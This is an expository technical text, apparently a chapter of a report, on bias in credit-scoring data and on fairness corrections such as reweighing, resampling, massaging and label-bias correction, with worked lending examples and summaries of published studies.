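Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of British applicants with a County Court Judgment, a court order over an unpaid debt. Staff may refuse these applicants even when the scorecard would approve them. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same features in the model's data, which do not include judgments. Twenty of them have a judgment, and only 10 of those 20 would repay. Staff refuse the 20 and approve the other 80, of whom 70 repay. The model learns a repayment rate of 87.5% for people with these features, when the true rate is 80%. Collecting more loans approved in the same way would not correct the error. A lender can create the same problem by deleting a feature that an earlier scorecard used, for instance to comply with a new privacy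 rule.

Prejudiced refusals can leave the observed repayment rate unchanged. If the officer refuses 20 of the 100 for reasons unrelated to repayment, about 64 of the remaining 80 will repay, which is still 80%. The refusals are unfair and leave fewer records to learn from, but the repayment labels still give the right rate for people with those features. An officer who uses relevant private information distorts the repayment data more than one who refuses people arbitrarily.

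A lender usually can't tell from its own records whether outcomes are missing at random, because it didn't record the facts that would settle the question. *Hidden Tails* tested what happens when a lender wrongly assumes that they are. It took the LendingClub loans, whose outcomes are known, and hid about 55% of them, choosing them so that the odds of default were three times as high among hidden loans as among visible loans with the same features. It then made 120 comparisons between pairs of models. Assuming that hidden and visible loans were alike produced a winner every time, but the wrong one in 16 comparisons. Allowing for a threefold difference in the odds produced no wrong answers, but left 83 comparisons undecided.

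### Loans with no final outcome

Approved loans can lack outcomes too, because many are still running when the lender trains its model. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event of interest occurred. In *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, Zhang and Weiss (2023) describe the standard way to record each case, with a time and a marker that shows whether the event happened then or the case was last checked then. They warn that leaving out censored cases when measuring discrimination can bias the result substantially.

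Suppose a lender made 100 three-year loans 18 months ago. So far 10 borrowers have defaulted, 20 have repaid early and 70 are still paying. If the lender drops the unfinished loans, as *Hidden Tails* did with the LendingClub data, it calculates a default rate of 10 out of 30, or 33%. If it counts them as good, it gets 10%. If 6 of the 70 later default, the true rate will be 16%. Dropping unfinished loans is safer when nearly all the loans are old enough to have ended, as most loans from 2012 would be by the late 2010s.

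A lender can avoid much of this by predicting default within a fixed period, such as 24 months, and using only loans at least that old. The model then learns from lending decisions and economic conditions that are two or more years out of date. If the lender has only recently begun to approve more people from a disfavoured group, this rule also removes most of that group's loans from the training data.

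Early repayment is harder to deal with. Someone who refinances with another lender after ten months has made every payment so far, but the first lender will never know whether that person would have made the rest. Kozodoi and colleagues treat early repayment as a cause of data missing not at random. People who can refinance are probably safer than those who can't, so the borrowers who remain will tend to be riskier than the original group.

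Applicants who turn down offers may also distort the sample. People with good credit records are more likely to have a better offer elsewhere, so those who accept a particular lender's loan may be riskier than those it approved. Rejections generally have the opposite effect, making borrowers look safer than applicants. The two effects could partly cancel out, but a lender has no reason to expect them to cancel equally in each group.

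### People without a credit file or a score

Besides these applicants, lenders miss people who have no credit record, and may be unable to score others whose records are too short or too old. In a widely cited 2015 count, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The bureau roughly halved that number in Kambara and Luce's *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (2025).

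| Share of US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The original data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the 2015 report counted them as having no record. It also made a smaller mistake in the other direction, counting people as having a credit record when their file showed only that a lender had once inquired about them.

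The correction makes little difference to lenders that rely on scores, because most of the people it affected moved from "no record" to "record but no score", and those lenders can't assess either group. The two groups together made up 19.3% of adults in the original estimate and 18.5% in the corrected one. By 2020 their share had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million people, of whom 7 million had no record. Kambara and Luce do not break the new figures down by race or income, so it is unclear whether the share fell for every racial and income group.

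Discouraged borrowers, who don't apply because they expect a refusal, may have good credit histories. Methods that estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants don't cover them, because those methods start from existing applications. A lender can leave discouraged borrowers out if it only needs to score the sort of people who apply now. But if it hopes a fairer model will attract people who used to stay away, its past applicants may not represent its future ones.

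### Thin files make scores less accurate

Even among people who have credit scores, some groups are at a disadvantage. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found in *Credit Access in the United States* that Black adults and people from low-income families have significantly lower scores by age 25, and that the gaps persist throughout adulthood. Scores may also be less accurate for some groups, which comparing average scores does not reveal.

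*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured this difference in accuracy among US mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2016. It got around the selective labels problem by using applicants' other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product, so the study could check whether people refused a mortgage later fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but the two were closely related among people who did get mortgages.

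The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. The AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

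Blattner and Nelson then tried to close the gap by training new models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features from credit reports. Fitting a separate model for each group or reweighting the data so that each group counted equally made almost no difference. The problem was mostly in the credit reports. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce the rest.

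A simplified version of their lending model shows why this costs good applicants loans. A lender that knows a score is noisy will give it less weight and rely more on the average for the applicant's group:

estimated quality = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = 1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of true quality)

If the two variances are equal, w is 50%, and someone who scores 10 points above average is treated as 5 points above average. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. The noise variance is then 4.84 times as large, and if nothing else changes, w falls to 17%. An applicant with the same score is then treated as only 1.7 points above average, which may not be enough for a loan.

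In the full model, which also includes the lender's other information, about 35% of minority applicants got mortgages, compared with more than 50% of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and removed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from approving good applicants whom lenders had refused. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also revealed that some applicants lenders had been approving were bad risks. These figures depend on the assumption that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is, a strong assumption when the law forbids them to use race.

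Noise may also explain two findings that seem to conflict. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that credit scores appear to understate the risk of delinquency for some groups, while putting people who always repay at a disadvantage. In a group with higher average risk, a noisy score will be too high for some people who later default and too low for many who never miss a payment. In simulations by Blattner and Nelson, noise alone could make the same score correspond to different default rates in different groups if the groups' underlying risks differed.

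If thin files are the main problem, lenders need more information about these applicants rather than a better algorithm. Many small Malaysian businesses, for example, have never borrowed. *AI-BAAM* found that adding these businesses' bank statements to the application form raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.65 to 0.81. The test covered only 245 applicants, 37 of whom had defaulted, so the true gain could be quite different.

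Blattner and Nelson point out that thin credit files can perpetuate themselves, which they call "credit score hysteresis". People with little credit history have less accurate scores and get fewer loans, so they still have little credit history the next time they apply.

### What happens when a lender retrains on its own approvals

A single lender can create a similar cycle. It approves people with its current model, waits to see whether they repay, adds them to the training data and trains a new model. The training data grows every year, but only with people whom an earlier version of the model approved.

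Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this process. Let C(t) be the bank's clients after round t, and M(t) the model trained on them:

C(0) = a random sample of people

C(t) = C(t − 1) plus everyone in a new random sample whom M(t − 1) approves

The people came from three datasets with known outcomes: 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, 31,389 loans from the Chinese platform PPDai and 121,974 LendingClub loans from 2017. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting. They were compared with an "oracle" model trained on the outcomes of everyone in each new sample, including the people the bank would have refused.

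The oracle's results stayed roughly constant. The accuracy of the bank's own model fell slightly in almost every setting, but its recall (the share of good applicants it correctly identifies) rose markedly, and its precision (the share of approved people who repay) stayed the same or improved a little. Scarone and Baeza-Yates conclude that someone who saw only the bank's figures would think the system was improving, even though its data were getting worse.

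Much of this follows from what enters the file. Suppose the bank starts by lending to 100 random people and then uses a model that never changes:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves, person repays | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Model approves, person defaults | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Model refuses, person would repay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model refuses, person would default | 35 | 35 | 35 |
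| Recall | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| Precision | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 74% | 74% |

The model is no better at finding good applicants after two rounds than it was at the start. Recall rises only because the bank stops recording the good applicants it misses.

An inconsistency in the paper makes the fall in accuracy harder to interpret. The text treats repayment as the positive outcome, so recall should be the share of repayers that the model identifies. But the paper reports 81% accuracy and 35% recall for a random forest on the Taiwanese data. About 78% of those clients repaid, so a model that identified only 35% of them could be at most 49% accurate. The figures make sense only if the positive outcome is default. If the simulation used the same coding, the bank would have been adding people it expected to default. Recall would rise under either coding, but accuracy might not fall.

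*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from one retrained on everyone's outcomes. In the example used for the proof, the model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Each retraining makes the model as confident as its settings allow, because its training data include no bad outcomes. This can happen even if the lender's decisions don't affect how people behave. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that simple ways of handling the missing labels do not guarantee fairness over time.

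Some of a lender's mistakes are also easier to discover than others. If its model underestimates the risk of lending to some type of applicant, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model overestimates the risk, the lender refuses those applicants and gets no evidence that it was wrong. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the 15 defaults among borrowers in the disfavoured group will appear in the next training file, but the 265 good applicants it refused will not. To learn about them, the lender would have to approve some people its model rejects, or find out how they repaid someone else.

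## How do reweighing and resampling balance the data?

A lender can change how much each of its records counts when it trains a model, though this can't recover the outcomes of people it refused. Reweighing assigns one weight to each combination of group and label, without changing the features or labels. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced it in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), and Kamiran and Calders developed it further two years later.

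### Deriving the weights

The aim is a training file in which a person's group gives no information about their label. Let a be the group, y the label, and P(a, y) the share of cases in the file with that combination. If group and label were independent, this share would be P(a) × P(y). Each case with the combination therefore gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

which is the share expected under independence divided by the actual share. In the weighted file, the combination has a share of exactly P(a)P(y). Adding up the two labels gives P(a), so each group keeps its share of the file. Adding up the groups gives P(y), so the overall approval rate stays the same too. Each group's approval rate is now P(a)P(approved)/P(a), or simply P(approved).

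In the example with 1,000 applicants, half belong to the disfavoured group and the lender approved 45% of all applicants. If approval were independent of group, 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of applicants would be approved members of the disfavoured group. The actual share is 15%, so reweighing gives each approved member of that group a weight of 22.5/15 = 1.5.

| Group and approval label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
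|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured, approved | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| Disfavoured, rejected | 350 | 0.79 | 275 |
| Favoured, approved | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| Favoured, rejected | 200 | 1.375 | 275 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 225/500 = 45%, and the demographic parity difference falls from 0.30 to zero.

However, reweighing does not change any individual label. The 265 good applicants in the disfavoured group whom the lender refused are still recorded as rejections, although each now has a weight of only 0.79. Reweighing also keeps the overall approval rate at the lender's 45%, even though 80% of the applicants would repay. It corrects only the imbalance between the groups, and does so only if their approval rates should be equal.

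### How a model uses the weights

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest total error, or loss, over all cases. With weights, each case's loss is multiplied by its weight before the total is taken:

total loss = Σ wᵢ × loss(predictionᵢ, labelᵢ)

Wrongly predicting a rejection for an approved member of the disfavoured group now adds 1.5 to the total, twice as much as the same mistake in the favoured group (0.75).

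The effect is easiest to see in a decision tree, which sorts past cases into small sets with similar features and predicts from the labels in each set. Suppose one set contains ten members of the disfavoured group, four approved and six rejected. Without weights, the approval rate is 40% and the tree predicts rejection. With weights, the approvals count as 6 and the rejections as about 4.7, so the rate is 56% and the tree predicts approval. For ten members of the favoured group with the same four approvals, the weights would lower the rate from 40% to 27%.

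Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, express this as a shift in each group's predicted log-odds:

shift = logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | group), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the approval labels, the shift is +0.65 for the disfavoured group and −0.61 for the favoured group. The formula holds in large samples for a logistic regression that has the right form and includes the group as a feature. If a lender leaves the group out, the result is less predictable, because the model can adjust only through features that correlate with group membership.

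Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate, and found that reweighing only about halved the gap in positive predictions, even though the model's inputs included each person's group. Reweighing left the rest of the gap because its weights depend on the groups' overall rates. Those rates (10% and 13.5%, for example) differed by only about 0.34 in log-odds, while the groups' log-odds differed by 0.7 among people with the same features.

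A credit example from a software company, MathWorks' *Bias Mitigation in Credit Scoring by Reweighting*, has a similar result. It trains a scorecard on 840 customers' default records, leaving age out of the model, then retrains it with weights for four age groups. The weights remove the whole gap in the training data. On the test data, the model still flags a larger share of under-30s than of people aged 45 to 59 as likely defaulters, but the gap falls from 54 percentage points to 39. The model's AUC falls from 0.669 to 0.639. The published rates imply that the test set has only 22 people under 30, and that the model flags three fewer of them after reweighing (16 instead of 19).

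### Models that respond weakly to weights

In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing had less effect on tree-based models than on logistic regression. For a minority group with a low base rate, the share of positive cases that the model missed fell by 11.2 percentage points with logistic regression, 5.4 with gradient boosting, and 4.3 with a single decision tree. This was partly because the trees had smaller gaps to begin with. Kamiran and Calders concluded that pre-processing works better with "unstable" learners such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when the data change a little. But their controlled test of stability used massaging, which changes labels, so the result may not apply to weights.

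In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) compared five learning algorithms on income and criminal justice data. Reweighing made little or no difference to nearest neighbours, a method that gives each person the most common label among the most similar past cases. They report that it eliminated bias in decision trees on several measures. One of these is an inequality index that reaches zero only if the model makes practically no errors, which suggests that they tested the trees on the same data they used to train them.

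In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights affect large neural networks early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training cases perfectly. Once the network fits every label, each case's loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a weight such as 1.5 changes almost nothing.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that reweighting helps early in training, using a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with weights it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

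Byrd and Lipton found that stopping training early or penalising large coefficients restores some of the weights' effect, so a lender could try either. But they argue that nobody knows how large the penalty should be to give the weights their intended effect. The problem may be milder in credit data, where a perfect fit is harder to reach because people with nearly identical features often have different outcomes.

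### Copying and dropping cases instead

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard information sheets on bias-correction methods, notes that reweighing doesn't work for models that can't use sample weights. This limitation matters again for tabular foundation models, which learn from many simulated datasets in advance and then make predictions from a new table without further training. Xia, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* that even strong recent ones such as TabPFN-3.5 ignore sample weights. They adapted TabPFN-3.5 to use weights with about half an hour of extra training on one GPU.

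Instead of weighting cases, Kamiran and Calders also propose resampling the data so that each combination of group and label has the size that reweighing would give it. In the example, that means 225 approvals and 275 rejections in each group. Uniform sampling draws that many cases at random from each combination, putting each case back after drawing it, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. On average this has the same effect as the weights, but two runs can produce different models.

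Preferential sampling chooses the cases deliberately. The lender first trains a model on the original data to score everyone's chance of approval. It then makes four changes:

- In the disfavoured group, it duplicates the 75 approved applicants with the lowest scores.
- In the same group, it drops the 75 rejected applicants with the highest scores.
- In the favoured group, it drops the 75 approved applicants with the lowest scores.
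- In the same group, it duplicates the 75 rejected applicants with the highest scores.

These people are all close to the boundary between approval and rejection. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have decided such cases, since a prejudiced officer would probably still approve an outstanding applicant and reject a hopeless one. Changes to the data near the boundary also move it the most. But the scores come from a model trained on the biased decisions, which weakens the method. If officers refused nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, its good applicants would get low scores, and preferential sampling would treat them as clear rejections.

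In the original experiments, preferential sampling usually reduced discrimination more than reweighing or uniform sampling. The main dataset labeled 48,842 people in a US census as having high or low income, and the share labeled high-income differed by 19.45 percentage points between men and women. With preferential sampling, the gap in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. These results are old and concern income rather than credit.

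Equal group sizes do not guarantee equal approval rates. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tried giving such models the same number of past cases from each group, because the models could not take weights. Each group in the example already has 500 applicants, so this method would leave the approval rates at 60% and 30%. Kenfack and colleagues got better results by selecting cases whose group was hard to predict from their other features.

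### Reweighing repayment labels

The formula works just as easily on repayment labels, but there it answers a different question. Of the 450 borrowers in the example, 390 repaid, or 86.7%. The weights are now:

| Group and repayment label | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured, repaid | 135 | 0.96 | 130 |
| Disfavoured, defaulted | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Favoured, repaid | 255 | 1.02 | 260 |
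| Favoured, defaulted | 45 | 0.89 | 40 |

In this data, the group that lenders have treated worse has the better repayment record. Reweighing pulls each group's repayment rate towards the overall rate, so it gives less weight to this group's good payers and more to its defaulters. A lender that applied reweighing to repayment records to help this group would make its members look riskier.

After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 86.7%. The rates should be equal, because the true rate among applicants is 80% in both groups, but 86.7% is too high. The formula uses only counts of borrowers, so it doesn't account for the 550 people the lender rejected. The weights also leave the favoured group overrepresented. If the groups' true rates differed, the weights would still equalise the rates in the data and hide a real difference in risk.

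Ionescu and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which a minority has the higher base rate and every label is correct. When that group made up 20% of the data, reweighing raised the share of its positive cases that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. When the group with the higher rate made up 80%, the share rose by only 2 points. The smaller group's rate shifts further because the larger group dominates the overall rate. Among the 450 borrowers, the shift is −0.33 for the disfavoured group and +0.14 for the favoured group.

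Reweighing also narrowed the gap between the groups in missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a lender would notice the worse results only by checking each group's errors separately.

Correcting for selection requires weights that reflect how likely each kind of applicant was to be approved, as in importance weighting. Even the right weights work only if every kind of case has some chance of being observed, a condition that Xia and colleagues state. LendingClub's 2012 repayment file, for example, has no borrowers with credit scores below 660 to reweight or duplicate.

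### Small groups and rare outcomes

A weight based on a small count can vary substantially by chance. The disfavoured group's 15 defaulters get a weight of 1.33, but with 150 borrowers and a 10% risk of default, the lender could easily have seen 11 defaults, which would have given a weight of 1.70, or 19, which would have given 1.12.

In a small group, one borrower can strongly affect the model. If a group has 20 borrowers and one default, and the overall default rate is 13.3%, that defaulter gets a weight of 2.67. The model then learns who defaults in the group mainly from this person's file, including anything unusual in it. If nobody in the group defaulted, the formula divides by zero, and no weighting or copying can balance the data.

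### Several protected attributes at once

Kamiran and Calders's method handles only one attribute with two values, but lenders have to consider race, sex and age together. Kamiran and Calders left combinations of attributes for later work, noting that Black women might be disfavoured and white women favoured even when women as a whole appear disfavoured.

Correcting for one attribute at a time is unreliable. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) point out that new weights for a second attribute can undermine the weights for the first. They tested 11 fairness methods, including reweighing, on five datasets. When a method corrected for one attribute, fairness on the attribute it ignored got worse in 57.5% of cases on average.

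The direct solution is to treat every combination, such as young women or older men, as a separate group in the formula. But each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of counts the lender needs. Two attributes and a label give eight counts, and four attributes and a label give 32. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, about 11% are women aged 25 or under. If they defaulted at the dataset's average rate of 30%, the group would include only about 33 defaulters.

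Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, avoid small groups by combining two attributes into one before reweighing. They compare three rules, shown here for age and sex:

| Rule | Who counts as disfavoured | Share of German Credit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Anyone young or female | 39% | Differences between young men, older women and young women |
| AND | Only young women | 11% | Bias against young men and older women |
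| XOR | Young men and older women | 29% | Young women, who count as favoured |

Reweighing with the XOR rule could harm young women. The rule puts them in the "favoured" group with older men, so even if young women had the lowest approval rate of all, their rejections would get the same weight as those of older men. That weight would be above 1 whenever the combined group had a higher approval rate than the disfavoured group. The OR rule is better because it counts young women as disfavoured, but it gives them the same weights as the rest of that group, so it can't give them a larger correction.

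Some attributes, such as age in years, have too many values to count each one. *FairReweighing* (2025) replaces the counts with estimated densities, which also lets it balance several numerical attributes together. In a test on US crime data, it corrected simultaneously for the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents in each community. Disparities linked to the Black and white percentages fell substantially, but a slight disparity may have appeared for the Asian percentage, which had shown none before.

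## How do methods change suspect labels?

A lender can reverse some of its past decisions in the training data instead of reweighting them. It then has to decide how many decisions were wrong, and which ones.

### Massaging

Massaging switches labels in pairs. One rejected applicant in the disfavoured group becomes an approval, and one approved applicant in the favoured group becomes a rejection. The total number of approvals stays the same, which Kamiran and Calders think suits a bank that can make only a limited number of loans. The procedure has five steps:

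1. Train a model, called the ranker, on the original data to score everyone's chance of approval.
2. List the rejected members of the disfavoured group, highest score first.
3. List the approved members of the favoured group, lowest score first.
4. Switch the labels of the top M people on each list.
5. Train the final model on the changed data.

Let n_d and n_f be the numbers of applicants in the disfavoured and favoured groups. Each pair of switches raises the disfavoured group's approval rate by 1/n_d and lowers the favoured group's by 1/n_f, so after M pairs

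gap = original gap − M × (1/n_d + 1/n_f)

The gap reaches zero when

M = original gap × n_d × n_f / (n_d + n_f)

In the example with 1,000 applicants, M is 0.30 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 75. Approvals rise from 150 to 225 in the disfavoured group and fall from 300 to 225 in the favoured group, so both groups have an approval rate of 45%.

The ranker picks people near the boundary because switching their labels should reduce accuracy the least, but those labels are not necessarily the wrong ones. Kamiran and Calders decline to guess which labels are wrong, because any guess would bias the evaluation towards methods that make the same guess. The ranker is also trained on the biased decisions, a weakness it shares with preferential sampling.

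Kamiran and Calders illustrate massaging with ten invented job applicants. Four of the five men got the job but only two of the five women, so changing one label in each group makes the hiring rates equal. Massaging relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) as hired and the hired man with the lowest score (69%) as rejected. Because the woman is a native and the man is not, the number of natives hired rises from five of six to all six, while the number of non-natives hired falls from one of four to none. The change closes the gap between the sexes but widens the one between ethnic groups.

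Like reweighing, massaging would work against the disfavoured group if a lender applied it to the repayment labels in the lending example. It would change the labels of five members of that group from repaid to defaulted, and those of five members of the favoured group from defaulted to repaid.

In tests by Kamiran and Calders on US census data, massaging and preferential sampling both gave better combinations of accuracy and equality than reweighing. Verma and colleagues later compared massaging with other methods on eight prediction tasks, using neural networks that had the protected attribute as an input. They trained 240 networks per task for most methods and, in one comparison, picked the network with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. Massaging cut the average gap from 14 percentage points to less than 0.1. But when they changed only the protected attribute, the prediction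 still changed for 6.3% of people, compared with 5.9% without correction. The networks therefore still used race or sex, even though approval rates were nearly equal.

Direct comparisons like this are useful because results from different papers are rarely comparable. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, reviewed 33 methods and concluded that differences in data, models and fairness measures prevent direct comparison. Researchers had tested 32 of the methods on the census income data, but only 15 on German Credit and one on credit card defaults.

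### Should the equal rate be 45% or 60%?

Suppose one consistent standard would have approved 300 people in each group. Then all 300 approvals in the favoured group were correct, and the lender wrongly refused 150 people in the disfavoured group. The right repair is 150 promotions and no demotions, which gives both groups an approval rate of 60%.

Massaging stops when both groups' approval rates reach 45%. Even with a perfect ranker, it corrects only 75 of the 150 wrong refusals and turns 75 correct approvals into wrong refusals, so the data still have 150 wrong labels.

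| Approval rate under the right standard | Correct repair | Wrong labels before massaging | Wrong labels after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 promotions | 150 | 150 |
| 45% | 75 promotions and 75 demotions | 150 | 0 |
| 30% | 150 demotions | 150 | 150 |

Each of the three repairs closes the gap by changing 150 labels. The lender therefore can't determine which one is right from the approval records or by choosing the repair that changes the fewest labels.

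A lender can use repayment records to check the demotions, because everyone massaging demotes has had a loan. Only 45 of the 300 approved people in the favoured group defaulted, so at least 30 of the 75 demoted people repaid. A lender that looked at these records before switching the labels might find that its borderline borrowers in the favoured group had been worth lending to. That would be a reason to promote more people in the disfavoured group instead of demoting anyone. The lender can't check the promotions this way, because it never lent to those people.

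Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argue for the midpoint in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011). In their model, a decision-maker scores each applicant fairly, adds a fixed bonus for the favoured group, subtracts the same amount for the disfavoured group, and approves anyone whose adjusted score is above a cut-off. If the groups are equally qualified, the bonus adds roughly as many approvals as the penalty removes, so the right approval rate is about halfway between the two recorded rates.

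Žliobaitė and colleagues also doubt that the number of approvals should stay fixed in lending. Credit applicants arrive one at a time, and a lender can approve everyone who qualifies, whereas a university may have to fill a set number of places. But with two groups of 500, averaging the groups' approval rates gives the same 45% as fixing the total. The rate changes only if the bias was lopsided, for instance if officers penalised one group without favouring the other.

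### Local massaging

Some of the gap in approval rates may have a legitimate explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university where women mostly apply to medicine, which is harder to get into, and men mostly apply to computer science. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men.

Local massaging groups applicants by an explanatory feature, here the programme, and equalises men's and women's acceptance rates within each group. The target is the average of the two rates in that programme.

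| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Recorded admission rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Rate after local massaging | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Labels switched | 40 promoted | 10 demoted | 10 promoted | 40 demoted |

After local massaging, the overall rates are 24% for women and 36% for men. The method has removed 10 points of the original 22-point gap, and the choice of programme explains the remaining 12. Ordinary massaging would switch 110 pairs of labels instead of 50 and remove the whole gap. Women would then tend to have better chances than men applying to the same programme.

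For mortgages, ordinary massaging would remove the whole 9-point gap in denials that Bhutta and colleagues found between Black and White applicants, while local massaging with their full set of controls would aim to remove about 2 points. But each combination of credit score, income, debt and county would contain very few people, so a lender would first have to merge the explanatory features into broader categories.

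Using the average rate within each programme also prevents the bias against women from continuing through their choice of programme. If the university instead kept the number of places in each programme fixed, medicine's admission rate would stay at 17% and computer science's at 43%. Medicine's rate is that low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university had treated unfairly. A model trained on the resulting data would learn to score medicine applicants lower.

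Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory feature to the law or to experts in the field. A poor choice can make discrimination look justified. In the census data, being recorded as a "husband" or "wife" explains much of the income gap between men and women, mainly because it reveals their sex. The method also assumes that past decision-makers discriminated directly, not through another feature. If loan officers avoided a neighbourhood because of its residents' race, treating neighbourhood as a legitimate explanation would leave those refusals uncorrected.

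### Correcting labels with learned weights

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum assume that true labels exist and satisfy some fairness constraint, such as equal approval rates. They also assume that the decision-maker tries to be accurate but has a bias of a certain size. They therefore model the recorded labels as the ones closest to the true labels among all those with that amount of bias. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

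This assumption gives a formula for the true labels:

P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) × exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Here x is an applicant's features, y is the label, and each function cₖ expresses one fairness constraint. The multipliers λₖ measure how strongly the bias acted. When the constraint is equal approval rates, the formula shifts the log-odds of approval by the same amount for everyone in a group.

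In practice, the algorithm gives each group one multiplier λ and weights each case by its label:

weight of an approval = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a rejection = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

The algorithm finds the multipliers by trial:

1. Set every λ to zero and train a model.
2. Subtract the overall predicted approval rate from each group's predicted rate.
3. Lower λ for groups above the overall rate and raise it for groups below, in proportion to the difference.
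4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from counts. This loop keeps adjusting them until the model's own predictions are even. For the lending example, if the model knew nothing but each applicant's group, it would settle on these weights:

| Group and approval label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured, approved | 150 | 0.65 | 98 |
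| Disfavoured, rejected | 350 | 0.35 | 122 |
| Favoured, approved | 300 | 0.35 | 104 |
| Favoured, rejected | 200 | 0.65 | 130 |

The method counts as label correction because the weights change the approval rate the model learns. If the lender approved 30 of 100 members of the disfavoured group with identical features, the weighted model learns an approval rate of 44.5% for such people, as it would if someone had changed about 15 of the refusals to approvals. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumption holds, training on the weighted labels is equivalent to training on the true labels for a slightly different mix of people. In the table, the disfavoured group's share of the total falls from 50% to 48%. Jiang and Nachum also see a legal advantage in leaving the labels alone, since training on changed labels might count as using falsified data.

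The result is again close to 45% because of the assumption that the recorded labels are the biased labels closest to the true ones. If the true approval rate were 60% in both groups, the closest labels with a 30-point gap would have rates of about 74% and 44%, not the recorded 60% and 30%. So for groups of equal size, the assumption implies that the lender favoured one group about as much as it wronged the other.

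The algorithm gives a different answer if the lender lists only the disfavoured group as protected. The favoured group then has no multiplier and keeps its 60% rate, and the loop raises the disfavoured group's λ until its rate is also 60%. Both answers satisfy the fairness constraint, so the lender needs another reason to prefer one.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where they knew the true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A model trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images. Training with their weights raised accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. But they had set the method's target for "2" at 10% of predictions, which was the true share, and a lender doesn't know the equivalent figure for its applicants.

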